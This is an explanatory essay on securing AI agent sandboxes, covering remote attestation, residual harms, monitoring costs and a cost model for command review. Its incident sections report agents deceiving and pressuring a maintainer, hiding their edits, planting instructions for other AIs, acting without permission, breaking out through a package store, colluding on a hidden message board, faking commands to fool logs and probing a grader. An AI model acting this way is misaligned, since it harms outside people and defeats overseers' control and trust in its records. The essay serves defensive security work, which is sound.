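Anthropic has since changed its procedures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also found misconfigured sandboxes in its own internal tests, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. It now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. The model under test first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This attempt should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. ITmedia reports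 that by October Anthropic had decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

Having the model search for a way out covers far more routes than a fixed checklist. It might even find a previously unknown vulnerability, like the one OpenAI's models used in July to escape from a sealed test environment. That environment would have passed an ordinary connection test, because it was closed until the models exploited the flaw. But a failed escape attempt is good evidence that a sandbox is secure only if the attempt was a good one. The SandboxEscapeBench results showed that one model may give up early and a newer one may succeed. A sandbox that held against an earlier model therefore needs a new test before a stronger one runs in it, even if its settings haven't changed.

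## Remote attestation of a sandbox

An operator can test a sandbox they run themselves, but a user who rents one depends largely on the provider's description, and descriptions can conflict. Nous Research describes Modal's sandbox as a virtual machine, while *AI agent sandboxing in 2026* (manveerc, 2026), a newsletter guide to the market, says that Modal uses gVisor. Running `dmesg` inside the sandbox might show which is correct, but a dishonest provider could fake the output.

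*Remote attestation* produces evidence that is much harder to fake. Hardware in the remote machine records which software started there and signs the record with a key that the machine's operator should not be able to extract.

### The exchange

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. It defines roles and messages but no particular protocol. The *attester* is the machine that has to provide evidence about itself, the *relying party* decides whether to trust the attester, and the *verifier* judges the evidence for the relying party. The verifier needs *reference values*, such as a list of acceptable measurements, and an *endorsement*, typically a certificate in which the hardware's manufacturer vouches for the key that signs the evidence.

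Suppose a harness is about to send a private repository to a rented sandbox and run `rm -rf build && pip install examplepkg` there. Before uploading anything, it asks for proof:

1. The verifier generates a *nonce*, an unpredictable number used once, and the harness passes it to the sandbox.
2. The sandbox returns *evidence*, a signed message that contains the nonce and measurements of the sandbox's software.
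3. The harness forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it issued, and that the measurements match its reference values.
5. The verifier returns a signed result. The harness compares this with its own policy and either uploads the repository or refuses.

Without the nonce, the provider could replay evidence that a well-configured sandbox produced last month. The harness must also verify that the machine receiving the repository is the one that produced the evidence. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that both sides must end up sharing a secret, because otherwise one program could pass the attestation and another could take over the session. A common solution is to include a hash of the sandbox's public key in the signed evidence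 and use that key to set up the encrypted connection.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the *background-check model*, after an employer who checks an applicant's claims with former employers. In their *passport model*, the sandbox gets the result from the verifier and presents it to any harness that requests it. That would suit a provider with thousands of customers, but the result may be hours old when a harness receives it.

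In both models, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until it has a valid result that satisfies its policy, so a sandbox remains unverified if the verifier is unreachable. In Hermes, by contrast, a plugin author's unverified claim is enough for the flag that turns off approvals to take effect. A result can contain several separate claims, so a harness could learn that a sandbox has its own kernel but that nobody has established where its traffic can go.

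### Where the measurements come from

A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file or a region of memory. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

In *measured boot*, each stage of a computer's start-up hashes the next stage before handing over control. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. Many computers store these hashes in a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a tamper-resistant component with its own signing key. Software cannot set the relevant TPM registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

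new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a malicious program that starts late cannot remove the traces of what started before it. The TPM inspects nothing itself and relies on other components for the hashes, so the verifier has to trust the first stage, which nothing measures.

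A rented virtual machine often has a virtual TPM, which is software. If the provider runs that software, the TPM's signature is only as reliable as the provider. *Confidential computing* avoids this by having the processor protect the virtual machine from the host and sign the evidence. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which encrypts the machine's memory and registers with keys that the hypervisor never has, detects tampering with the memory, and signs a measurement of the machine's initial state. Intel's TDX has much the same design. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, notes that TDX does little to separate parts of a service that run inside the same protected machine.

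If the initial state includes little more than firmware, measured boot has to record the software that loads afterward. Intel's design has extra registers for these measurements, and on AMD machines a protected virtual TPM can store them.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that customers split off from servers they rent. Amazon's hypervisor signs the evidence, which includes hashes of the enclave's image, so the user has to trust Amazon. An enclave has no lasting storage and no network connection of its own, only a local channel to the server it came from. Valid evidence therefore shows that all outgoing traffic passes through that server. It does not cover the software on the server, which decides where the traffic goes next.

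Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs Kubernetes pods inside confidential virtual machines and can withhold secrets until a machine has passed attestation. The attestation evidence can include the hash of a policy that limits the host's requests to software in the machine, such as a request to start another process. The policy does not restrict the pod's network traffic.

### Protection in the opposite direction

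Confidential computing mainly protects a workload from its host. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as an adversary. An agent sandbox is instead meant to protect the host from the workload. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) calls the protection that confidential virtual machines provide "reverse sandboxing".

Encrypted memory does not stop an agent from deleting a shared directory or sending a key to an open network. It also keeps out security tools that run on the host, as Claude Cowork's virtual machine does.

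The evidence still helps in judging a sandbox. An ordinary container on the host cannot obtain a genuine SEV-SNP report of its own, so a genuine report tied to the connection shows that the harness's code will run in a virtual machine with a separate kernel. This supports the kernel-boundary property, but it does not show that the agent has the machine to itself. Bodea and colleagues' system, for example, puts many agents in one confidential machine and separates them by other means.

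Attestation can also confirm that the sandbox started with a known egress filter, if the filter is part of the measured image. A harness can withhold the repository or a credential until the sandbox passes attestation. This protects the user's data from the provider, but the agent can still leak whatever it receives.

### Signatures, provenance and identity

Software companies already use several other kinds of signed statement, which a harness could easily accept as evidence of isolation by mistake. Sigstore is a set of tools for signing software, including container images, and recording the signatures in a public log. SLSA is a framework for *build provenance*, a signed record of the source code and build system behind a piece of software. SPIFFE is a standard that gives each running service an identity that the services it calls can verify.

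| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open about egress |
|---|---|---|
| Image signature (Sigstore) | Who signed the image, and that it has not changed since | Whether anyone restricted the network when starting it |
| Build provenance (SLSA) | Which source code and build system produced the image | Whether the source code contains a filter, and whether the filter is on |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | Which service is calling | What that service can reach |
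| Hardware measurement | Which software the machine started with | Rules enforced outside the machine, and changes since it started |
| Property certificate | That a certifier attributes the property to software with this measurement | Whether the certifier was right |

A sandbox could pass the first three checks and still have an open network. Its image might come from a reputable company, with public source code and a valid identity, but the operator might have forgotten the firewall rule. The signatures are still useful for checking where software came from. In the `examplepkg` case, provenance could reveal that the package did not come from its supposed project.

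*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed framework for governing the identities of AI systems, similarly argues that under SPIFFE an agent can present a correctly issued identity while running a compromised model in a manipulated environment. It recommends hardware attestation to fill this gap, but adds that governance also requires evidence about the agent's capabilities.

### From a hash to a property

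A hash identifies one exact piece of software, while a label such as `docker` can refer to many configurations. But a harness that recognises a hash still needs information from another source about what the software does. Ordinary attestation certifies which program is running, but the relying party wants to know how the program behaves. Haldar and colleagues considered this the most serious weakness of ordinary attestation, since an attested program can still have bugs or be malicious.

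Hashes also change with every update. Haldar and colleagues note that users may apply any subset of patches, so the number of possible versions grows exponentially with the number of patches. Ten independent patches allow 1,024 combinations, each with its own hash. A verifier that lists approved hashes will tend to fall behind, and users may delay security updates to stay on the list.

Also in 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* proposed attesting a platform's properties instead of its exact configuration. Their main worry was competition. If a film company could see exactly which software a customer ran, it could refuse to deal with anyone using Linux, even if Linux protected the film equally well. Attesting the full configuration, later known as *binary attestation*, also gives potential attackers a detailed description of the machine.

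Their solution adds a certifier that both sides trust. The certifier examines a configuration S, concludes that it has a property P, and signs a certificate containing both. The machine's TPM separately signs the configuration S′ that is actually running, together with the relying party's nonce. The relying party accepts if:

- both signatures are valid;
- S′ = S, so the running configuration is the certified one;
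- P is the property the relying party asked for;
- the nonce is the one it sent.

In one version, the machine proves all this without revealing S by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement while disclosing nothing else. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) later set out a protocol for the general approach.

For the rented sandbox, P could be "connections to the package index succeed, and connections to any other address fail". A certifier would run negative tests on the provider's image, examine its filter and sign a certificate for the image's hash. When the provider patches the kernel, the certifier repeats these checks and signs a certificate for the new hash. The harness's rule can stay the same because it refers to P.

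One objection is that this only moves the trust to the certifier, and Sadeghi and Stüble accept that both sides must trust the certifier fully. Ideally, the hardware would determine the properties itself, but they considered this difficult and perhaps impossible in practice. A certificate can also suddenly become wrong. When Karp announced the containerd flaws in June 2026, a certifier would have had to withdraw any certificate that depended on an affected version, and harnesses would have had to receive notice of the withdrawal. Sadeghi and Stüble mention short-lived certificates as a simple remedy but find them unsatisfying.

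The certifier may also depend on fees from the providers it examines, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Even so, a certificate is better than an unsupported claim by a plugin's author. A specialist can spend weeks examining one image that thousands of harnesses use, and a false certificate can be traced to whoever signed it. However, one mistake by a shared certifier affects all of those harnesses at once.

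Haldar and colleagues suggested relying less on certificates and more on enforcement. They used a *trusted virtual machine*, by which they meant a program that runs portable code, like the Java virtual machine, rather than a simulated computer. It can analyse the code, monitor it as it runs and enforce a policy requested by the relying party. The policy might, for example, require a program to use a restricted interface that prevents arbitrary network connections. Ordinary attestation then has to cover only the trusted virtual machine and the software beneath it. The prototype supported a simplified peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing application.

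This method does not transfer directly to coding agents, which run shell commands and compiled programs. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that such native code is too low-level for their kind of analysis. But the same division of labour is useful for agents. If a fixed component enforces the egress rule on everything else, the verifier can attest that component and does not need the hash of every package the agent installs.

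### Changes after the measurement

Attestation, like an operator's own inspection, leaves a gap between checking the sandbox and using it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attester's state might change immediately after it produces evidence. The nonce doesn't close this gap, because it shows when the machine signed the measurements, not when it took them. A sandbox that started on Monday can sign Monday's boot measurements on Friday with a fresh nonce.

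Sadeghi and Stüble's scheme assumes that nobody can overwrite the measured configuration after start-up, which they thought hard to achieve with the operating systems of their time. An agent, however, often has to change its sandbox to do its work. For example, `pip install examplepkg` adds software that nobody measured at boot, and the package's installation code may alter more of the system if it gains root. A measurement of the whole sandbox will soon be out of date, but only the part that enforces the limits has to stay fixed.

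Some researchers want to attest an agent's behaviour as well. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This attestation is closer to a signed monitoring record than to proof of isolation, and its value depends on which actions AEGIS observes.

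### Rules outside the measurement

Mounts and firewall rules are often the most important settings, but the hardware may not measure them. Cloud providers commonly filter traffic on the host or elsewhere in their network, so two sandboxes could have the same measurement even though one can reach only the package index and the other can reach the whole internet. A measurement of the sandbox's software also may not show that the host has shared a directory with the sandbox, or that the harness will copy changed files back to the user's machine, as Hermes does.

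A filter outside the sandbox's virtual machine is safe from the agent, but the attestation evidence doesn't cover it. A provider could move the filter into the virtual machine so that the measurement includes it, but an agent that gained control of that machine's kernel could then switch the filter off.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) addresses this problem with two confidential virtual machines. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other runs the supervisor, which enforces the rules on files and network access. The agent's machine has no usable network or storage device of its own, so all its files and connections go through the supervisor's machine. The processor's firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. The supervisor keeps the real credentials, gives the agent fake ones, and swaps in the real ones for requests to approved sites.

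The signed evidence identifies the software in both machines. It also shows that they share a private channel and that the agent's machine cannot share memory with the host. This comes much closer to attesting to limits on the agent's outbound traffic than a hash of the agent's image does. The user supplies the list of permitted sites separately, when creating the agent. Airlock records the hash of each policy it loads in a log tied to the attestation evidence, so a verifier has to check that log to learn which sites the agent could reach.

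In the running example, a verifier could confirm that the sandbox enforces a policy allowing network access only to the package index. The policy would still apply even if `examplepkg` took over the agent's kernel. The files policy could also have protected `build` from deletion if the user had asked for that.

Airlock still requires a good deal of trust. The supervisor's machine includes a Linux kernel, several policy programs and the software that serves files. Together these are far larger than anything Anderson would have considered fully verifiable, and the agent can send them crafted requests. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude misuse of authorised services and do not claim to remove every covert channel. An agent colluding with the host could still encode data in the timing of certain hardware accesses.

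Airlock's measured overhead was moderate. File-system performance and network latency for small messages each worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent tasks, though large package downloads could slow down. These numbers are approximate. No commercial processor yet had the Arm features that Airlock requires, so the team imitated them in software on a small development board.

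Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues, runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors, which are already on sale. It puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to isolate them from the software that supervises them. Agents can reach the network only through that software, which checks calls to tools and other agents against a policy. The measurements include the supervising software, the agent's code, the language model, the policies, and each request and its result.

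Bodea and colleagues report that attestation takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, or about 25 seconds in total. A request and its result add another 0.2 seconds. Repeating the platform check before each of 300 commands would add over 40 minutes to a session. Omega therefore checks the platform once per user and reuses earlier measurements, which is practical as long as the supervising software has not changed since.

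The team used an automated prover to verify Omega's attestation protocol, assuming that the underlying hardware evidence is sound. The prototype lacked the design's isolation based on privilege levels, and the team tested it without the measured boot that would link the hardware's signature to the supervising software. The results are therefore good evidence about Omega's speed but weaker evidence about how well it would contain a hostile agent.

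### Attacks on the hardware

Both Omega and Airlock exclude physical attacks, but a cloud provider has physical access to its machines. BadRAM, a physical attack published in December 2024, used a tampered memory module to defeat SEV-SNP's attestation, and AMD responded with a firmware update. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used a device placed between the processor and its memory to extract attestation keys from Intel machines.

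An attacker with a stolen key could sign false evidence for a sandbox that has no protection. A verifier that accepts any genuine machine from the manufacturer would probably accept this evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter option in which the verifier trusts only particular devices, such as those in a building that the relying party controls, but this is little help to someone renting from a cloud.

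Attestation also depends on the verifier keeping its reference values up to date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to the review of funding applications, notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware design, the manufacturer's attestation service and how recent the reference values are. A verifier with outdated values might approve firmware that has a known flaw.

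Physical attacks are probably a minor concern for most users of agent sandboxes. The agent is a tenant and cannot insert a device into the server, so these attacks matter mainly if the provider or someone with access to its data centre is dishonest. A forgotten firewall rule is much more likely, and attestation catches that only if it measures the firewall rules.

Few agent sandboxes seem to offer remote attestation yet. In February 2026, manveerc compared the main open-source options and found only one that could run under confidential computing, Microsoft's LiteBox. It supported SEV-SNP but was still experimental and had no production users. The comparison did not cover attestation by commercial providers in any detail. A harness that requests signed proof today should therefore handle providers that cannot supply it, and treat any properties it cannot test itself as unverified.

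## Harms that isolation does not prevent

Even if a harness receives every proof it requests and the sandbox isolates code as specified, the argument for skipping checks also assumes that an isolated command cannot harm anything that matters, and that the checks' only purpose is to prevent such harm. Nous Research makes a narrower claim for Hermes, that destructive commands in a container "can't harm the host". This is true in a perfect sandbox, but users also care about things that are not on the host. *Residual harm* is the harm that code can do while its sandbox works as intended.

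### Six residual harms

Work stored in the sandbox is the easiest to lose. Hermes normally keeps a Docker container's workspace between sessions, so after a month the workspace may contain generated data and unfinished code that exist nowhere else. If the agent then runs `rm -rf build` there, the user loses everything in that directory, even though the sandbox worked as intended.

An agent can also disclose data that the user put into the sandbox. For example, an agent repairing a faulty import of customer records needs some of those records. If it can reach a public bug tracker, it might ask for help there and include the row that caused the error, with a customer's name and address. This can happen without an attacker, and with records that were supposed to be in the sandbox.

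Credentials that the user forwards into a container let the agent act on other machines. Nous Research warns that code in the container can read any forwarded variable, such as a GitHub token, and send it elsewhere. Code can also do damage without stealing the credential. With a forwarded database password, for example, the agent can delete a table on a remote server. Hermes checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns, which includes the database commands for deleting and emptying tables. It skips this check in a container, even though these commands do the same damage from there as from a laptop.

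An egress list controls which sites the agent can reach, but usually not what it does there. An agent given access to GitHub to download a library may also be able to open an account, write to the library's maintainers and propose changes to the code.

Resource limits cap how much computing power code can use at once, but not how long it can run. Hermes's sample configuration gives a container one processor core and 5 GB of memory. A cryptocurrency miner hidden in `examplepkg` could stay within both limits for as long as the container runs, and in a rented sandbox the user would pay for the computing time.

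Finally, the user takes the finished code out of the sandbox to use it. If the agent installed `examplepkg` and added it to the project's dependencies, the package will now run on the user's laptop, on the build server and perhaps on customers' machines, with whatever access it has there. It may cause harm on those machines even if it did nothing harmful in the sandbox. A security flaw in code the agent wrote would spread in the same way.

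An isolated command can therefore do serious harm, but restoring the pattern checks that Hermes skips would catch few of these cases. The checks would flag the recursive deletion and the database command. They would probably miss the bug report, the message to a maintainer, the miner and the extra dependency, because none of these needs a command on the published list.

### AISI's runs with live internet

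The clearest evidence of harm that isolation does not prevent comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because the agents there did not escape their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous hacking.

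Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people harmful files and planted instructions for other AI tools to find. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it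 depended on human vigilance.

The agents acted over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately opened. None tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. A harness that only verified the virtual machine would have missed all 19 actions.

The observed rate of 10 in 122 runs, about 8%, is a poor estimate of how often agents behave this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Errors in some task prompts also led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, although some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and it is still unsure when they understood that their targets were real.

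AISI asked the agents to hack and disabled the cyber classifiers that members of the public would face, so the 8% rate is almost no guide to how an agent fixing a failing test would behave. But disabling the classifiers removed a form of monitoring and left the sandbox in place. The runs therefore show what can happen when isolation is the main safeguard apart from the model's own training. A harness that skips its checks in a sound sandbox relies on much the same safeguards. Whatever the rate, a single case also refutes the claim that isolated commands cannot cause harm.

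AISI found the problem because its general security monitoring detected traffic to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. It now plans finer network controls, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target through software that the target trusts, such as a popular library. In an evaluation published on 28 September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

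If AISI tested the models under the same conditions, changing the model was enough to make these attacks more common. Inspecting the sandbox would not have revealed the difference.

OpenAI's system card, which reports Astra's test results, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's safety overview also rates Astra as significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says that the launch announcement left out less favourable independent tests, though the system card does describe them. In those tests, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without receiving it. Socket sells software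 security, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

Both sets of results may be right, since internal Codex tasks are probably mostly everyday programming, while AISI used its simulations to look for one kind of attack. An operator who knew only the Codex figures could reasonably have relaxed monitoring of Astra, which would have been a mistake for security work.

### The Hugging Face incident

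In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install packages from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. From 8 July they exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories.

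METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. The researchers analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

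Because the agents defeated the network isolation, the break-in itself cannot show what isolated code can do. Two episodes within it are better evidence.

Agents could use the message board without breaking into anything. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another as files in Artifactory, using the shared credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages. In July they put messages in directory names, which according to Wijk and colleagues took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Lampson described a similar leak through storage in 1973. On the board, agents pooled their results and reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

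In the other episode, agents broke into an application that a customer was running in a rented sandbox on Modal, gained root inside the customer's container, and used it as a relay and a base for their activity against Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Isolating the container from Modal's host did not stop the agents from using it to attack another company.

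### Monitoring as a source of knowledge

A record of what an agent tried in a sandbox can help people decide where else to use the agent, even if the attempt did no damage. The argument's last premise, that checks exist only to prevent harm, overlooks this use.

During one training run at OpenAI, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice website, but the site's interface did not allow this. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to gain root access for itself, and changed the time. This damaged nothing of value, but the training process rewarded the agent, which makes similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later reviewed the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of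 the attack. Anyone who had followed the trend at the time would have had good reason to keep that model away from a shared package store.

Records can also show which tasks make such behaviour more likely. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Even without knowing what causes these patterns, an operator can check that each task has a solution and watch long attempts more closely. AISI is adding checks that tasks are solvable to its own tests.

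Reading transcripts can also correct a plausible explanation. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. If that is right, moving the answers somewhere safer would not have removed the main motive.

A model could cheat on a test without leaving its sandbox, and the inflated score would mislead anyone who relied on it. To check for this, AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

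These are reasons to keep and read records, but not to bring back approval prompts. Hermes already stores the commands it runs, and one of its tools searches the user's past approvals and suggests which commands to allow permanently. Hermes could also check commands run in containers against its pattern list and record any matches without interrupting anyone.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed ways to appear to run one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the logs correctly recorded what each agent submitted but not what then ran. Logs of a command's effects, recorded outside the sandbox, would be harder to fake.

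### The costs of watching everything

A common reply is that monitoring everything costs too much, invades privacy and produces alarms that nobody reads.

Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free model access for the Hugging Face investigation, or roughly $300 per transcript, although part of this went to experiments. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". Routine monitoring is far cheaper. *Shall We Approve?* reports a cost of about two cents per task. A company could have a model review every session and investigate in depth only the few that look serious.

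Privacy is a harder problem, because a full record of an agent's work includes much of its user's work. Hermes masks passwords and tokens when it suggests new rules from past approvals, but Nous Research notes that the underlying database still holds each command as it ran, including any credentials. A security log can thus become another place to steal credentials from. Monitoring an agent's reasoning may expose even more, since agents often restate the confidential material they are working on.

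The concern about false alarms is also justified. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier, would raise 4,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. Investigating these would take 2,000 hours at half an hour each, and people would probably stop reading the alarms, as they do with approval prompts.

At OpenAI, however, people did read the alarms. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made Artifactory fail, and the next day staff found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They rebuilt the service. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the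 agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is sensible if the alternative is that outsiders bear the risk. But the rule can work only if severe alerts are rare and mostly correct.

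### How much to watch sandboxed agents

Developers have a good case for relying on the container alone for some tasks. If a container is disposable, holds only public data, and has no credentials or network access, most of the remaining harms disappear. The user still has to review the finished code, but an approval prompt before each `rm` would not help with that. Ordinary agents are also much less dangerous than those in the cyber tests. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions of OpenAI's products.

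This conclusion does not apply to every container. For example, Nous Research recommends the exempt backends for messaging services, but an agent that answers messages for a business will often need network access, private data and at least one credential.

OpenAI now aims to monitor the model's reasoning and actions in all workloads where the model can use tools, whether or not they run in a sandbox. It previously focused this monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and covered research workloads less. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

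OpenAI made both estimates itself after the event, when it had already improved its detection of this kind of behaviour, so they probably overstate how well the system would catch something new. In ordinary Codex use, Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it might never have checked a note left in a permitted package store.

Monitoring the reasoning also has limits. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Most harness builders also could not copy OpenAI's approach if the model's developer withholds the raw reasoning. OpenAI itself allowed Wijk and colleagues to quote only thirty snippets of it.

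The two positions partly reflect different risks. OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents at a time, some on unreleased models with safeguards switched off, alongside shared services. A hobbyist with one agent in an empty container does not need a security team on call. But if the hobbyist gives the container network access and a GitHub token, code inside it can alter real repositories, even though the container is as isolated from the host's files and kernel as before.

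## Setting monitoring by verified properties

The hobbyist's GitHub token shows why the level of monitoring has to depend on both how reliable the isolation is and what the code can damage while it holds. Comparing the cost of a review with the losses it prevents accounts for both.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a harness can send each command to a model for review before running it. The review is worthwhile if

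p × d × (q × L_out + L_in) > c

- p is the probability that the command is harmful.
- d is the share of harmful commands that the review stops.
- q is the probability that the sandbox fails to isolate the command.
- L_out is the additional loss if it fails.
- L_in is the residual harm if isolation holds.
- c is the cost of one review, including delays and false alarms.

The expression in brackets is the average loss from one harmful command. Multiplying it by p and d gives the average loss that reviewing one command prevents.

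The following numbers are invented. One command in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001), and review stops 80% of harmful commands (d = 0.8). A harmful command costs $500 if isolation holds and another $50,000 if it fails. A review costs two cents. The harness knows only that the backend is called `docker`, and 5% of sandboxes with that name are unsound, so q = 0.05. The value of a review is then

0.0001 × 0.8 × (0.05 × $50,000 + $500) = $0.24

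which is twelve times its cost.

Now the operator tests the sandbox with a check that catches 98% of unsound sandboxes and passes every sound one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sandbox is unsound although it passed:

q = (0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.001 / 0.951 ≈ 0.001

Out of 1,000 sandboxes, the check passes 950 sound ones and 1 of the 50 unsound ones. With q = 0.001, a review is worth $0.044, still more than twice its cost. A better check would not change the decision, because the $500 of residual harm makes a review worth $0.04 even in a perfect sandbox.

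Finally, the operator removes the credentials from the sandbox, which lowers L_in to $20. A review is now worth $0.0056, and the harness no longer needs to review commands before they run.

| Value of one review | Credentials present (L_in = $500) | Credentials removed (L_in = $20) |
|---|---|---|
| Backend's name only (q = 0.05) | $0.24 | $0.20 |
| Sandbox passed the check (q = 0.001) | $0.044 | $0.0056 |

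Neither emptying the sandbox nor testing it is enough by itself. If an operator empties the sandbox without testing it, the result hardly changes, because the possible loss outside the sandbox is so large.

The operator who makes both changes and drops the review also ends up safer. Before the changes, the harmful commands that review missed cost an average of six cents per command the agent ran. Afterwards, with no review, the average loss is 0.7 cents. Over a session of 300 commands, the average loss falls from $18 to about $2, and the operator saves $6 in reviews.

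The result depends partly on who reviews the commands. If a person takes 30 seconds per command and their time costs $60 an hour, c is 50 cents. Even if they caught every harmful command, they would prevent only 30 cents of loss per command in the untested sandbox, so on these numbers approving every command by hand is never worthwhile. Software monitoring can be much cheaper. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. For a session with 300 commands and $10 of computing, that would add $2, or less than a cent per command. However, OpenAI's system starts with classifiers that read the model's internal activity, which most harness builders cannot access.

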